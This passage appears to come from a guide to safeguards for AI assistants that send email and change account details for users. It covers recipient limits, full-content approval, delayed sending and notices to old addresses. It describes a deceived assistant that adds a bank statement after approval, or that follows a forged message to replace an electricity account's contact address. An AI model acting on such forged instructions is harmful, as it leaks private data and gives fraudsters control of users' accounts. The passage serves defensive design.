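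Spending limits don't cover this case, because emailing the bank statement costs nothing. A limit on email would have to specify permitted recipients and kinds of attachment. The assistant could reply to the electricity company's saved address without approval, but only draft messages to anyone new. Software outside the model could hold outgoing messages for ten minutes so the user can cancel them. An approval should cover the recipient, the text and every attachment, or a deceived assistant could add the bank statement after the user approved the reply. Reading all that takes longer than checking a payee and an amount, so users are more likely to approve out of habit.

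For tasks beyond payments, OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes Custom Rules, which let users set their preferences for what dots may do. It also describes a separate check before dots act.

Changes to an account can be reversible in principle but hard to reverse in practice. If the assistant acts on a forged message and replaces the contact address on the user's electricity account, the company can restore the old one. But its bills, warnings and password-reset links now go to the fraudster, so the user may not find out for months. The company can reduce this risk by sending a notice to the old address and waiting a few days before making the change. The notice has to reach the user directly, because an assistant that was fooled by the forged message might treat it as routine and archive it.
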